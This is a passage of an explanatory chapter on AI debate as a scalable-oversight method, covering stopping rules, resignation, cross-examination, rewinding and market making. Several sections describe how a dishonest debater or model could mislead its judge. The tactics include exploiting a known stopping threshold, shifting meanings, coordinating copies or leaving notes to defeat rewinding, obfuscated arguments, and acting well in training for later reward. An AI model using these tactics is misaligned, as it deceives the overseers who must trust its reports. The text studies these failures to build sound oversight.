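Suppose a judge reads 100 debates of up to six turns and may stop early once it is 90% confident who won. In 60 debates, it reaches 90% confidence after turn 2. It is right in 48 of these, or 80%, so it is somewhat overconfident. In the other 40, it never reaches 90% confidence, reads all six turns and is right in 28.

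With early stopping, the judge gets 48 + 28 = 76 debates right and reads 60 × 2 + 40 × 6 = 360 turns. Suppose the judge instead reads all 600 turns. In 9 of the 12 debates where it would have stopped with the wrong answer, a later turn exposes the misleading point. In 3 of the 48 where it would have stopped with the right answer, a later turn misleads it. It then gets 76 + 9 − 3 = 82 debates right.

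Other proportions give different results:

| Early mistakes that later turns correct | Correct early verdicts that later turns overturn | Right with early stopping | Right at full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12 | 3 of 48 | 76 | 82 |
| 6 of 12 | 6 of 48 | 76 | 76 |
| 3 of 12 | 9 of 48 | 76 | 70 |

More generally, let *e* be the share of early verdicts that are right, *c* the probability that later turns correct a mistake, and *m* the probability that they overturn a correct verdict. Full length gives more correct verdicts when

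(1 − *e*)*c* > *em*, or equivalently *c*/*m* > *e*/(1 − *e*).

In the example, *e* is 0.8, so for reading on to improve accuracy, later turns must be more than four times as likely to correct a mistake as to overturn a correct verdict. If 90% of the judge's early verdicts were right, the ratio would have to be more than nine. An overconfident judge therefore has more to gain from reading on than a well-calibrated one, which can reasonably stop early.

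Stopping early also allows more debates, since 600 turns are enough for about 167 shortened debates but only 100 full ones. The larger set would contain about 127 correct verdicts and 40 wrong ones, compared with 82 and 18 in the full debates. If the mistakes were random, a developer might well prefer the larger set for training, but debaters can learn to cause them on purpose.

### Arguing for an early verdict

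Suppose Bob defends the wrong answer and can open with either of two arguments:

| Bob's opening | Judge's confidence in Bob at first | Judge's confidence in Bob after Alice's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A striking but false claim | 92% | 20% |
| A modest claim that is hard to refute | 70% | 45% |

Bob does better with the modest claim if the judge always hears Alice's reply, but with the false one if the judge stops at 90%, because he then wins before Alice can answer. A known threshold also forces Alice, the honest debater, to lead with her most persuasive point, and she may never get to finish if the correct answer takes three turns to explain.

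*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* argues that debates without a fixed length discourage lying, because there could always be another round in which the opponent exposes the lie. This works only if the debaters can't predict when the judge will stop. An AI system that trains against the same judge in thousands of debates can learn the judge's threshold for stopping even if nobody reveals it. Showing the debaters the judge's current probabilities makes the threshold easier to learn.

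A threshold can also favour whoever speaks first. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns, and each statement has a 50% chance of taking the judge past the threshold in its speaker's favour. Otherwise it changes nothing. Alice wins on turn 1 half the time, on turn 3 an eighth of the time, on turn 5 a thirty-second of the time, and so on. Her total chance of winning is

1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3,

even though the debaters are equally good. When she wins, she has also had one more turn than Bob. The designer can remove this advantage by letting the judge stop only after both debaters have had the same number of turns. If both make a convincing statement in the same round, the two cancel out and the debate continues, so each debater wins half the time.

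Equal turns don't guarantee that the loser has answered the decisive point. If Bob convinces the judge with the second statement of a round, both debaters have spoken equally often, but Alice has had no chance to reply.

### Guaranteeing a reply

Under a *right of reply*, the judge may rule against a debater only after that debater has had a chance to answer the point that convinced the judge. If the reply changes the judge's mind, the other debater gets a reply too. The debate ends when a reply fails to change the likely verdict or when the turns run out.

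In the first version of the 100 debates, suppose that the debater about to lose always has the next turn. Most of the misleading early points have an obvious answer, so 7 of the 9 corrections come on turn 3, along with 1 of the 3 late errors. The other 52 debates end there, while the 8 in which the reply changed the judge's mind run to turn 6:

| Rule | Debates right | Turns read |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at 90% | 76 | 360 |
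| Stop at 90%, after one reply | 82 | 444 |
| Read every turn | 82 | 600 |

With the right of reply, judging a shortened debate is as accurate here as judging the full one, because the important answers come quickly. If those answers took three more turns, a single reply would help much less.

Kenton and colleagues found that a reply can help a weak judge. They weakened the judge in their mathematics debates and compared three formats: Alice's solution alone, the solution with Bob's criticism, and the solution and criticism followed by Alice's reply. Accuracy after training was highest with the reply and lowest with the solution alone. Training with the weakened judge and a reply produced nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and no reply. The reply gave Alice two turns to Bob's one, so giving both sides equal time is not always the best way to help the judge.

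A *minimum length* is easier to enforce. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests requiring judges to continue for at least one more round after the first round and after any change of mind. The extra round after a change of mind is close to a right of reply, but the one after the first round gives weaker protection, because a debater who knows the judge may stop after round 2 can save a misleading point for that round.

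A *random stopping time* makes saving such a point risky. Suppose the debate has a 25% chance of ending after each turn, and Bob's chance of winning equals the judge's confidence in him. If we ignore everything after Alice's reply, Bob's false claim wins 0.25 × 92 + 0.75 × 20 = 38% of the time, and his modest claim wins 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 45 = 51%. The false claim is better only if the chance of ending before Alice replies is above 53%. But a quarter of the debates would end after a single statement, so the designer should allow random stopping only after both sides have presented their case.

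Some researchers try to get the same effect by leaving debaters unsure about the length. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) forbids debaters to write a concluding paragraph, since more rounds may follow. This may work for a model that is new to such debates, but a model that trains on debates of a fixed length will learn where they end.

The debate could also continue until both sides pass, as in Go. Each debater can then answer anything the other says, and the judge can't cut either of them off. But a debater who is losing has no reason to pass. Another statement might change the judge's mind, and if it doesn't, the debater loses anyway.

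### A reason to resign

The same problem affects resignation. If a loss counts the same whenever it comes, a debater with any chance of winning should keep arguing, and one with no chance gains nothing by resigning. Irving and colleagues' debates would then usually end at the turn limit.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* deliberately applies its length penalty only to the judge. If it also penalized debaters for each turn, a debater who expected to lose might make worse arguments to lose sooner. Letting that debater resign would remove the need to argue badly, but penalizing both sides would still give them a shared interest in short debates, so the game would no longer be zero-sum.

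Debaters have a reason to resign when they are likely to lose if resigning loses them fewer points than losing the debate. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, but a debater who resigns loses only 0.8 points and the opponent gains 0.8. A debater with probability *p* of winning expects *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points from continuing, so resigning is better when 2*p* − 1 < −0.8, or when *p* is below 10%. The designer can move this cutoff by changing the 0.8. A higher cutoff saves more turns but leads more debaters to give up on debates they could have won.

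The rule works only if debaters can estimate their chance of winning fairly accurately. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested this in 60 three-round policy debates between ten language models. After each speech, the debaters privately estimated their chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% at the end, although two opponents' true chances can't add up to more than 100%. In 61.7% of the debates, both final estimates were 75% or higher. Even models that faced a copy of themselves and were told their chance was exactly 50% raised their estimates to 57% by the end.

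Debaters this confident would rarely resign at a 10% cutoff. However, Prasad and Nguyen prompted the models without training them. A debater trained with an extra 0.2-point penalty for losing after choosing not to resign might learn to make better estimates.

Researchers sometimes rule out resignation. Chen and colleagues told their debaters to argue for their answer until the end and never concede it. This makes sense when one side has to defend a wrong answer, because a debater who resigned immediately would leave nothing to judge. However, experiments with this rule can't show how well resignation works.

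A resignation can be wrong too. If Alice has the right answer but can't find a reply to Bob's objection, she may resign, and Bob then wins without a verdict from the judge. A designer could estimate how often this happens by taking a random sample of debates that ended in resignation, having a fresh copy of the model take over for the debater who resigned, and counting how many it goes on to win.

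## Holding debaters to their earlier statements

A debater who is losing can also change what it is defending. Suppose Alice opens with the claim that a trip to Alaska costs less than $1,000. Bob adds up the flights, and by the last turn Alice is arguing that the hotel costs less than $1,000, which is true and which Bob can't answer. A judge who goes by how the debate ended will side with Alice, but comparing her last statement with her first shows that she has abandoned her claim about the whole trip.

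Under the transcript rule, the judge has both statements but must notice the change without help, and in a long debate the judge may have forgotten the first statement by the time the debater makes the second. Designers can instead write rules that bind debaters to their earlier statements, so that a debater who departs from one loses or at least gets caught.

### Choosing the lie in advance

Irving and colleagues tested precommitment in the same pixel-revealing game they used to measure the effect of speaking order. The game uses images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection for training image classifiers, and the judge is a small neural network. The debaters can't misreport a pixel, so the liar can deceive only by choosing which pixels to show. The judge identifies the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four when the pixels are chosen at random.

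Without precommitment, the judge picks the likeliest of the ten digits at the end, and the liar wins if the pick is wrong. With precommitment, the liar names a false digit before the first pixel, and the judge decides only whether that digit or the true one looks likelier. Averaged over both speaking orders, the results were:

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins without precommitment | Honest wins with precommitment |
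|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Precommitment cut the liar's share of wins from 40.3% to 14.8% with four pixels and from 25.6% to 11.1% with six.

With or without commitment, the liar wins exactly when a false digit ends up looking likelier than the true one. So commitment did not help just by giving the judge an easier question, with two options instead of ten. The only difference is that a committed liar must choose the false digit before seeing the honest debater's pixels. The liar even got the benefit of its best choice, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them worked.

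To see why adapting the lie helps so much, suppose the image shows a 5. One pixel would rule out an 8 and another would rule out a 6, but the honest debater has time to reveal only one. The liar wins by waiting to see which digit is ruled out, then revealing pixels that fit the other. A liar who has already named the 8 loses, because the honest debater reveals the pixel that rules it out. Irving and colleagues take this to illustrate why short debates can work at all, because a declared argument leaves fewer possibilities to cover. That would fit the larger gain with four pixels, where the honest debater has the least time to cover them.

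Both sides chose their pixels with a tree search that could query the judge, so the figures approximate the results of the best possible play against this one network. They are less informative about debates in words, where a debater held to an earlier sentence can often keep the sentence but change what it means by it. This isn't possible with "It is an 8", which has only one meaning.

### Questioning a copy from an earlier turn

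Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how they met this problem at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They had people debate physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater ignored questions or pretended not to understand them.

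The researchers then made the debaters split their arguments into short claims and continue the debate on one of them. This pinned the dishonest debater to a claim, but not to a meaning. In one debate about an iceberg with air inside it, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The argument needs "the iceberg" to mean two things:

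| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | If it did, would the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ice and the air in it | No | Yes |

If the honest debater attacks either half, the dishonest debater can switch to the meaning that makes that half true. The judge can't simply penalize ambiguity, because with a limit of 250 characters per argument, the honest debater will be ambiguous too.

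Barnes and colleagues' remedy is *cross-examination*:

1. The honest debater picks an earlier statement and writes a question about it, such as whether "the iceberg" includes the air.
2. A copy of the opponent answers. The copy dates from the moment the opponent wrote the statement and has seen nothing since.
3. The honest debater reads the answer and attacks whichever half of the argument it makes false.
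4. If the opponent later claims to have meant something else, the honest debater quotes the copy's answer to the judge.

The copy doesn't know which half the opponent is about to attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. The questioning also happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends no time on it unless a debater quotes it.

A contradiction is decisive because the judge is instructed to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A debater therefore loses if there is compelling evidence that it has misled, however strong its other points are. The statements must contradict each other in meaning. A commenter on the post noted that "dog" and "canine" should usually count as the same answer. Evasion carries a milder penalty. A debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later, since the opponent can quote the refusal.

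The questioner may put the same question to several copies of the opponent, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show. This makes it risky for the opponent to vary its answers. If each copy says "ice alone" with probability *p*, ten copies give both answers with probability 1 − *p*<sup>10</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>, which is 99.8% when *p* is ½ and still 65% when *p* is 0.9. But an honest debater whose copies misread the question 2% of the time would contradict itself in 18% of sets of ten. Showing the judge all ten answers would make an occasional slip easy to recognise.

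In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle more questions. The halving method for PSPACE works only if the judge can read each memory state Alice reports. If the states are too long, she can describe them only vaguely, and her description of a midpoint may fit both halves of the run. With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice as she was at the start of the debate for any single bit of memory at any step. If the copies answer consistently, their answers amount to a full record of the run. When Alice's result is false, some step in that record doesn't follow from the one before. Bob steers the debate to that step, and the judge compares the few bits involved. Barnes and colleagues report that this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs may be exponentially long.

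### Objections to cross-examination

Bob can steer towards the bad step only if he can predict what Alice's copies will say. Barnes and colleagues assume that he can, because both debaters are copies of one model. A commenter doubted this, arguing that two copies racing to solve separate puzzles would each think about their own puzzle and learn nothing about the other's. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal activations as well as their weights, like one model with two outputs.

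A dishonest debater benefits from agreeing with its own copies while staying unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose if they choose different moves. Each team can work out any method the other uses to coordinate. The researchers think this game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

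Experiments with people need a substitute for copying a debater. In one proposal, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner reads the debate up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads both answers and guesses which came from Bob's partner, and Alice's team wins the debate if the guess is correct. A commenter pointed out that any team with less than an even chance of winning should challenge immediately, since a blind guess is right half the time. Another commenter suggested yes-or-no questions, with Alice winning if Bob and his partner disagree, but admitted that she could then ask something so obscure that two honest people would answer differently. Barnes and colleagues had not tried the team version when they wrote.

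The most serious limit is that a debater can use an opponent's earlier statement against it only if the debater can find the flaw in that statement. One researcher, playing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes, gave the dishonest side an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because without friction its conclusion would permit a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't say which step failed. Asking a copy of the opponent what it meant doesn't help if neither debater knows where the mistake is. Prover-estimator debate is meant to avoid this problem by having the second debater estimate probabilities instead of locating the flaw.

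### Writing out every step

Barnes and colleagues' copies reveal commitments that a debater never wrote down. When the reasoning is short enough to write out, a debater can commit to all of it at once. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) proposes debates in which the honest debaters, as well as the judge, need only a manageable amount of computing. The original PSPACE theorem put no limit on the debaters' computing power. In these newer debates, one side carries out a computation and commits to its steps, the other disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step.

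A step can call for human judgment. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) treats the computation as a plan in ordinary language, some of whose steps put a question to a person. Suppose the question is how many of 400 customer complaints allege fraud. Alice says 31 and writes a line for each complaint, of which these are three:

| Complaint | Alleges fraud? | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
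| 211 | No | 16 |
| 212 | Yes | 17 |
| 213 | No | 17 |

Bob disputes line 212. The judge reads the complaint for that line, finds that it concerns a late delivery, and declares Bob the winner. If the complaint had alleged fraud and the addition was right, Alice would have won. The judge reads one complaint instead of 400, and the result is reliable because a wrong total requires at least one wrong line. Alice wrote every line before Bob chose one, so she can't move the error. Bob, however, may have to read all 400 complaints to find the error, which is about as much work as Alice did.

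Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge needs to read. The *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, counting both the question and the transcript, for the honest side to have a winning strategy. The debaters may write as much as they like.

They represent the computation as a circuit of *s* gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob either accepts them or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge then reads:

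- the number of the gate Bob named, which takes log₂ *s* bits
- the output Alice gave for that gate, which is one bit
- its two inputs, which are two more bits.

The judge reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits in total, where *s* is the number of gates in the computation. For about a million gates, that is 23 bits, and doubling the number of gates adds one more bit.

No judge can do much better. A judge who reads *ℓ* bits, choosing each based on the bits already read, can look at fewer than 2<sup>*ℓ*</sup> different positions across all possible debates. So if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. Letting the judge choose at random doesn't help in the cases of most interest.

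Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is that the questions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a fixed hint of reasonable length for each length of question. It contains everything that debates of reasonable length can settle, so in theory a judge needs to read only a tiny part of the transcript.

The proof gives a way to convert any debate under the transcript rule into one under the commitment rule, provided the judge is a program. After the last statement, Alice writes out every step the program would take in judging the complete transcript, and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. The winner under good play stays the same, and the judge has far less to read.

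This works only if both debaters can run the judge's procedure themselves. They can't if the judge is a person relying on a sense of who argued better, because that can't be written out as steps. The measure also ignores effort, since it counts only bits, and one of those bits might be the answer to a hard question about a complaint. As in Hintikka's games, a single mistake about the disputed step reverses the verdict.

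### Rewinding the model

When the debater is an AI model, the judge can rewind it as well as consult a written record. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) let the judge save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask something else. The restored model has no memory of the first question, so that question can't affect its second answer. The researchers call this exchange a *rewindable interactive proof*. It involves only one model and works even if that model is dishonest, whereas debate needs at least one side to argue for the right answer.

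Here the model claims to have carried out a long computation that involved putting many questions to a person or a database. The check has four parts:

1. The model makes a record of every step, including all the answers it received, and encodes it so that any two different records differ in many places. It doesn't send the record, which would be too long to read.
2. The judge asks for a few entries, restoring the model before each request to the state it was in when it had just fixed the record.
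3. Some of the entries test whether the claimed result follows from the recorded answers.
4. Others reveal a random sample of the recorded answers, which the judge compares with what the person or database really says.

A small sample would probably miss a single wrong answer, so Guan and colleagues assume that the computation is *robust*, meaning its result stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. A false result then requires more than that fraction to be wrong. If the result is false and ε is 0.3, the chance that 80 random checks all miss the wrong answers is at most 0.7<sup>80</sup>, or less than one in two trillion.

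The main theorem covers every robust computation whose questions are short. The judge first reads a description of the computation, and needs to do this only once even if the model later runs it on many inputs. A model with the right result then always convinces the judge. A model with a wrong result, however powerful, succeeds at most a third of the time, and the judge can make this chance as small as it likes by repeating the check. The number of answers the judge verifies depends on ε, not on the length of the computation. The rest of the judge's work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the input and the result, while an honest model's work is proportional to the size of the computation.

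As a first test, Guan and colleagues retrained the MNIST judge from the debate experiment. They showed it many random six-pixel views of an image and computed whether most of its verdicts favoured a given digit. As the number of views rose from 256 to about 67 million, the checker verified a median of between 74 and 80 verdicts. At the largest size, the computation itself used 840,000 times as many. Checking was faster than redoing the whole computation only above about seven million views, and at 67 million it took an eighth of the time. For the other side, producing the proof took about 60 times as long as the computation alone. These timings put the method at a disadvantage because the experiment looked up each verdict in a table instead of running a model.

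The test shows that the method runs, but not that tasks like this one need it. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can estimate a majority vote by sampling a few dozen views, without a proof. They also selected images on which the vote was robust, and assumed that saving and restoring added no overhead, although restoring a large model means copying its state.

The guarantee fails if the model can store anything that survives the rewind. An agent that can write to a file or send a message could leave itself a note about the first question. Cross-examination has the same weakness, since copies that can communicate can agree on their story. Otherwise the two methods differ in who does the work:

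| | Cross-examination | Rewinding |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks the questions | The opposing debater | The judge |
| Who has to be honest | One of the debaters | Nobody |
| What exposes a consistent lie | An opponent who finds the flaw | Random checks against a trusted source |
| What it applies to | Arguments in ordinary language | Computations that can tolerate some wrong answers |

Like precommitment with the digits, both make the liar settle on one lie before learning which part of it will be challenged. A consistent answer can still be false, so it needs a separate test. Guan and colleagues note that a restored model is much like a second witness who can't talk to the first, and they prove that rewinding is exactly as powerful as questioning several such witnesses. By a classic theorem, such questioning can decide exactly the problems in NEXP, the class that Barnes and colleagues reached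 with cross-examination.

Rewinding would also give AI debaters a practical form of cross-examination, because a saved state is exactly the copy that the questioner needs.

### When an honest debater changes its mind

A rule that binds debaters to their earlier statements can punish them for correcting mistakes, as when Alice loses for replacing Alaska with Hawaii even if Hawaii is the best answer. Irving and colleagues concede that this would be unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn as they go. They defend the rule by saying they care about the end of training, when both debaters should already be using the best arguments available. A debater that repeatedly has to correct itself should have thought longer before committing, and losing trains it to do so.

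This is a reasonable answer for fully trained debaters, but it doesn't help someone who needs a verdict on one particular question. It also doesn't account for what debaters learn from the rule during training. Suppose Alice realises halfway through a debate that her answer is wrong, but still has a 30% chance of winning if she defends it. If admitting the mistake means certain defeat, she does better to defend it, so the rule rewards the kind of lying it was intended to prevent. The discount that gives losing debaters a reason to resign would help here too. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, defending the mistake is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so she should admit it if that would lose her less than 0.4 points.

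A designer can also hold debaters to fewer of their statements. In Barnes and colleagues' rules, a debater may cede an objection, which then becomes part of its own argument, and it stakes the debate only on the objections it challenges. Alice could accept that the flights to Alaska are not on sale and continue her argument about the remote cabin. But the judge can't conclude much from a concession. If Alice has a 90% chance of winning after ceding a false objection and only an 85% chance of refuting it, she should cede it. Barnes and colleagues say they haven't worked out how a judge should interpret ceded objections.

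Rules that decide a debate on a single step are the harshest on honest mistakes. If the question was whether more than 20 complaints allege fraud, one misread complaint wouldn't change the answer, but Alice would still lose if Bob disputed that line. Guan and colleagues' judge is just as strict, because it accepts only if every check passes. With 80 checks, an honest model that recorded 1% of the answers wrongly would be accepted 45% of the time (0.99<sup>80</sup>). A judge who tolerated up to eight failures would almost always accept that model, and would accept one that recorded 30% wrongly less than once in 10,000 attempts.

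Strictness also affects how debaters learn. Barnes and colleagues worry that if judges reliably reward only perfect honesty, a model that becomes somewhat more honest may gain nothing. A commenter replied that when both debaters lie, the one who lies more often will usually get caught first, so greater honesty should still be rewarded. The commenter added that this depends on how much judges reward a debater for being right about irrelevant details.

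Barnes and colleagues' other method for human debaters doesn't punish the change. When a debater gives an answer that the opponent didn't expect, the debate returns to the round in question. The debater states what it means, and the debate continues from there, with the opponent free to choose a different attack. An honest debater can correct itself and lose only the turns since that round, while a dishonest one gains nothing by changing its position. But a debater who expects to lose could keep going back to prevent the debate from ending, so the method relies on good faith. With AI debaters, the designer would have to limit the number of returns, and a debater that had used them all would be bound by whatever it said next.

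## Scoring each stage of a debate during training

Under any winner rule, the training algorithm has to turn the result into feedback on individual statements. A single reward at the end of the debate treats all of a debater's statements alike. If Alice makes three statements and loses, the algorithm makes all three less likely, even if the first two were excellent and she lost only because of the last one. A *stage score*, which rewards or penalizes a single turn, can correct the last statement without discouraging the first two. But it can also teach debaters to pursue high stage scores even when doing so makes them less likely to win the debate.

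### Rewarding changes in the judge's opinion

One kind of stage score avoids this problem in principle. Suppose the judge states the probability that Alice is right before anyone speaks, *p*₀, and again after every turn. After turn *t*, Alice receives the change in that probability, *p*<sub>*t*</sub> − *p*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, and Bob receives the same amount with the opposite sign. Over a debate of *T* turns, Alice's total is

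(*p*₁ − *p*₀) + (*p*₂ − *p*₁) + … + (*p*<sub>*T*</sub> − *p*<sub>*T*−1</sub>) = *p*<sub>*T*</sub> − *p*₀.

The probabilities between the first and the last each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The debaters can't influence *p*₀, so Alice can raise her total only by raising *p*<sub>*T*</sub>. In a debate of fixed length, optimal play is therefore the same as if she received a single reward of *p*<sub>*T*</sub> at the end.

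| Turn | Speaker | Judge's probability for Alice | Alice's stage score | Bob's stage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | | 0.5 | | |
| 1 | Alice | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | Bob | 0.4 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 3 | Alice | 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | +0.1 | −0.1 |

A statement's effect may show only later, so training algorithms usually credit it with all the rewards that follow it. Here these add up to the final probability minus the judge's opinion just before the statement. Alice's opening earns 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and her closing statement earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Bob's statement earns 0.1 even though he ended up behind, because Alice's probability was 0.7 just before he spoke and 0.6 at the end. A single final reward would give Alice's two statements the same credit. The finer feedback requires the judge to give four opinions instead of one.

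*Potential-based reward shaping* assigns a number called a potential to every situation and adds the change in potential to the learner's ordinary reward at each step. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that this leaves a single learner's best strategy unchanged. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to several learners in 2011, proving that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. Debate requires the extended result because Alice's best strategy depends on Bob's. Devlin and Kudenko also found that shaping can change which equilibrium the learners reach, so two ways of scoring with the same optimal play may still produce different debaters.

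Because of the cancellation, stage scores also keep the judge's faults. If the judge usually ends up believing whoever spoke last, the scores will favour the last speaker just as a final reward would.

### What breaks the equivalence

Many training algorithms *discount* later rewards, for example by multiplying them by 0.9 for each turn that passes. The terms no longer cancel, and an early lead becomes valuable in itself. With this discount, the debate in the table is worth 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.092 to Alice. A debate in which the judge's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, stays there for a turn and then drops to 0.58 is worth 0.3 − 0.81 × 0.22 = 0.122. Alice would prefer the second debate, although it leaves the judge less convinced. The designer can restore the cancellation by including the discount factor γ in the score, as Ng and his colleagues did. If each turn earns γ*p*<sub>*t*</sub>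 − *p*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, the discounted total is γ<sup>*T*</sup>*p*<sub>*T*</sub> − *p*₀, which again depends only on the final opinion. Debates are short enough that the designer could also do without discounting.

Debaters who care only about the next turn are a more serious problem. In the earlier example, Bob chooses between a striking false claim and a modest one. The false claim raises the judge's confidence in him to 92%, but Alice's reply cuts it to 20%. The modest claim raises it to 70%, and her reply lowers it to 45%. If the judge started at 50%, the false claim earns Bob 0.42 immediately and the modest claim earns him 0.20. After Alice's reply, the totals are −0.30 and −0.05. If Bob looks only one turn ahead, he will choose the false claim, as if the judge applied the prefix rule after every statement.

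A win-or-lose verdict also changes the best strategy. Suppose Alice can make a safe argument that leaves the judge at 60%, or a risky one that leaves the judge at 95% or 35% with equal chances. The risky argument averages 65%, so it does better under stage scores. But if the judge names the more likely winner, the safe argument always wins and the risky one wins half the time. Adding a final score of *v* − *p*<sub>*T*</sub> after the verdict, where *v* is 1 if Alice wins and 0 if she loses, removes this difference. Her total becomes *v* − *p*₀, so she should play exactly as she would for the verdict alone.

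If the judge can stop the debate early, the total score depends on the probability when the judge stops, so debaters gain from being ahead whenever a stop is likely.

Alice can also influence the starting value, *p*₀, if the judge first gives a probability after hearing her answer. An answer that goes from 80% to 90% earns her 0.1, while one that goes from 20% to 70% earns her 0.5, so she scores higher with the answer the judge ends up believing less. Setting *p*₀ to one half in every debate prevents this.

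### A separate debater for each turn

Irving and colleagues considered a more radical way to score individual turns, by treating each turn as the work of a different debater. At step *n*, Alice<sub>*n*</sub> and Bob<sub>*n*</sub> each make a statement. The judge sees all the pairs and decides who won each one. Alice₇ then has no reason to defend a lie or a slip by Alice₂. If Alice₂ said the passport could not arrive in time and Alice₇ knows it can, Alice₇ can say so and win her own pair. A single Alice would have to choose between defending the mistake and losing.

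Judging a statement from the middle of a debate may be much harder than judging the whole debate. An amateur can count the score at the end of a game of Go but can't say which moves were mistakes, even with a record of the whole game. In a debate about a holiday, the judge may be sure that Bob's point about the passport won him the debate but not know whether Alice's remark about hotel prices helped or hurt her.

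The designer could score each pair of debaters by the change in the judge's probability. But every debater would then care about only one turn, which creates an incentive to make misleading claims. Giving every Alice the same final score removes that incentive, but it turns the game back into ordinary debate. Irving and colleagues point out that the version with many debaters can therefore reproduce any two-player debate, but they know of no natural way to reproduce the many-debater version with two players. They add that equilibria are harder to compute with more than two players, and that the most impressive self-play results had come from two-player zero-sum games.

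### Rewarding changes in a forecast

Looking only one turn ahead would do less damage if the score depended on where the judge will end up rather than on what the judge thinks now. Evan Hubinger's proposal in *AI safety via market making* (2020) works this way. It uses two models, a predictor and an adversary, and a person who eventually answers a yes-or-no question:

1. The predictor states the probability that the person will answer yes at the end of the process.
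2. The adversary writes an argument intended to move that prediction as far as possible, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and revises its prediction.
4. The models repeat the last two steps until the prediction stops changing or they reach a limit, and the person then answers.

The training algorithm rewards the predictor for coming close to the person's final answer, and it rewards the adversary at each step for how far the prediction moved. After training, the developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary. Hubinger compares the predictor to a market maker who quotes a price, and the adversary to a trader who can influence the event people are betting on.

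Bob's false claim would add little to his score here if the predictor is good. The person might be 92% convinced after reading it, but the predictor's forecast should hardly change, because a later argument is likely to show that the claim is false.

However, the adversary's rewards don't cancel, because every movement counts as positive, whether up or down. If the prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.7, then to 0.4, then to 0.6, the adversary earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7. If it had presented the same evidence all at once, the prediction would have moved straight from 0.5 to 0.6, and the adversary would have earned 0.1. An adversary that plans ahead would therefore release mixed evidence one piece at a time.

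Hubinger wants the adversary to be *myopic*, caring only about the current step, so that it should produce everything it has on one side at once. The predictor must also be myopic, because a prediction that influences the person could make itself come true. Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar whenever their information changes your mind, but Paul Christiano had rejected this because the liar could split the information into tiny pieces. Hubinger considers the need for myopia an advantage because he expects it to be easier to check whether a model plans ahead at all than whether its plans extend beyond the current debate. A debater whose plans did extend further could behave well in training for the sake of later rewards. He offers no experiment to support this conjecture about how well developers can inspect models.

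The predictor's answer is what the person would believe after hearing the persuasive arguments on every side, and that belief may still be false. A commenter on the post also objected that market making can need many more steps than debate. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,000 numbers, and each argument may add only two numbers together. A debate using the halving method needs only about ten rounds. In market making, the person has to reach the total from the arguments alone, so about 1,000 arguments are needed. Letting the adversary cite the predictor's answers to smaller sums would shorten the process, but most questions outside arithmetic have no obvious "smaller" version.

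*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) proposes market making for groups of language models, which buy and sell claims at prices that an automated market maker posts.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Every method so far works only if somebody can show what is wrong with a false argument. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports that this often fails in debates between people. A dishonest debater can build an *obfuscated argument*, which is so long that neither side can find its flaw, although both know it has one.

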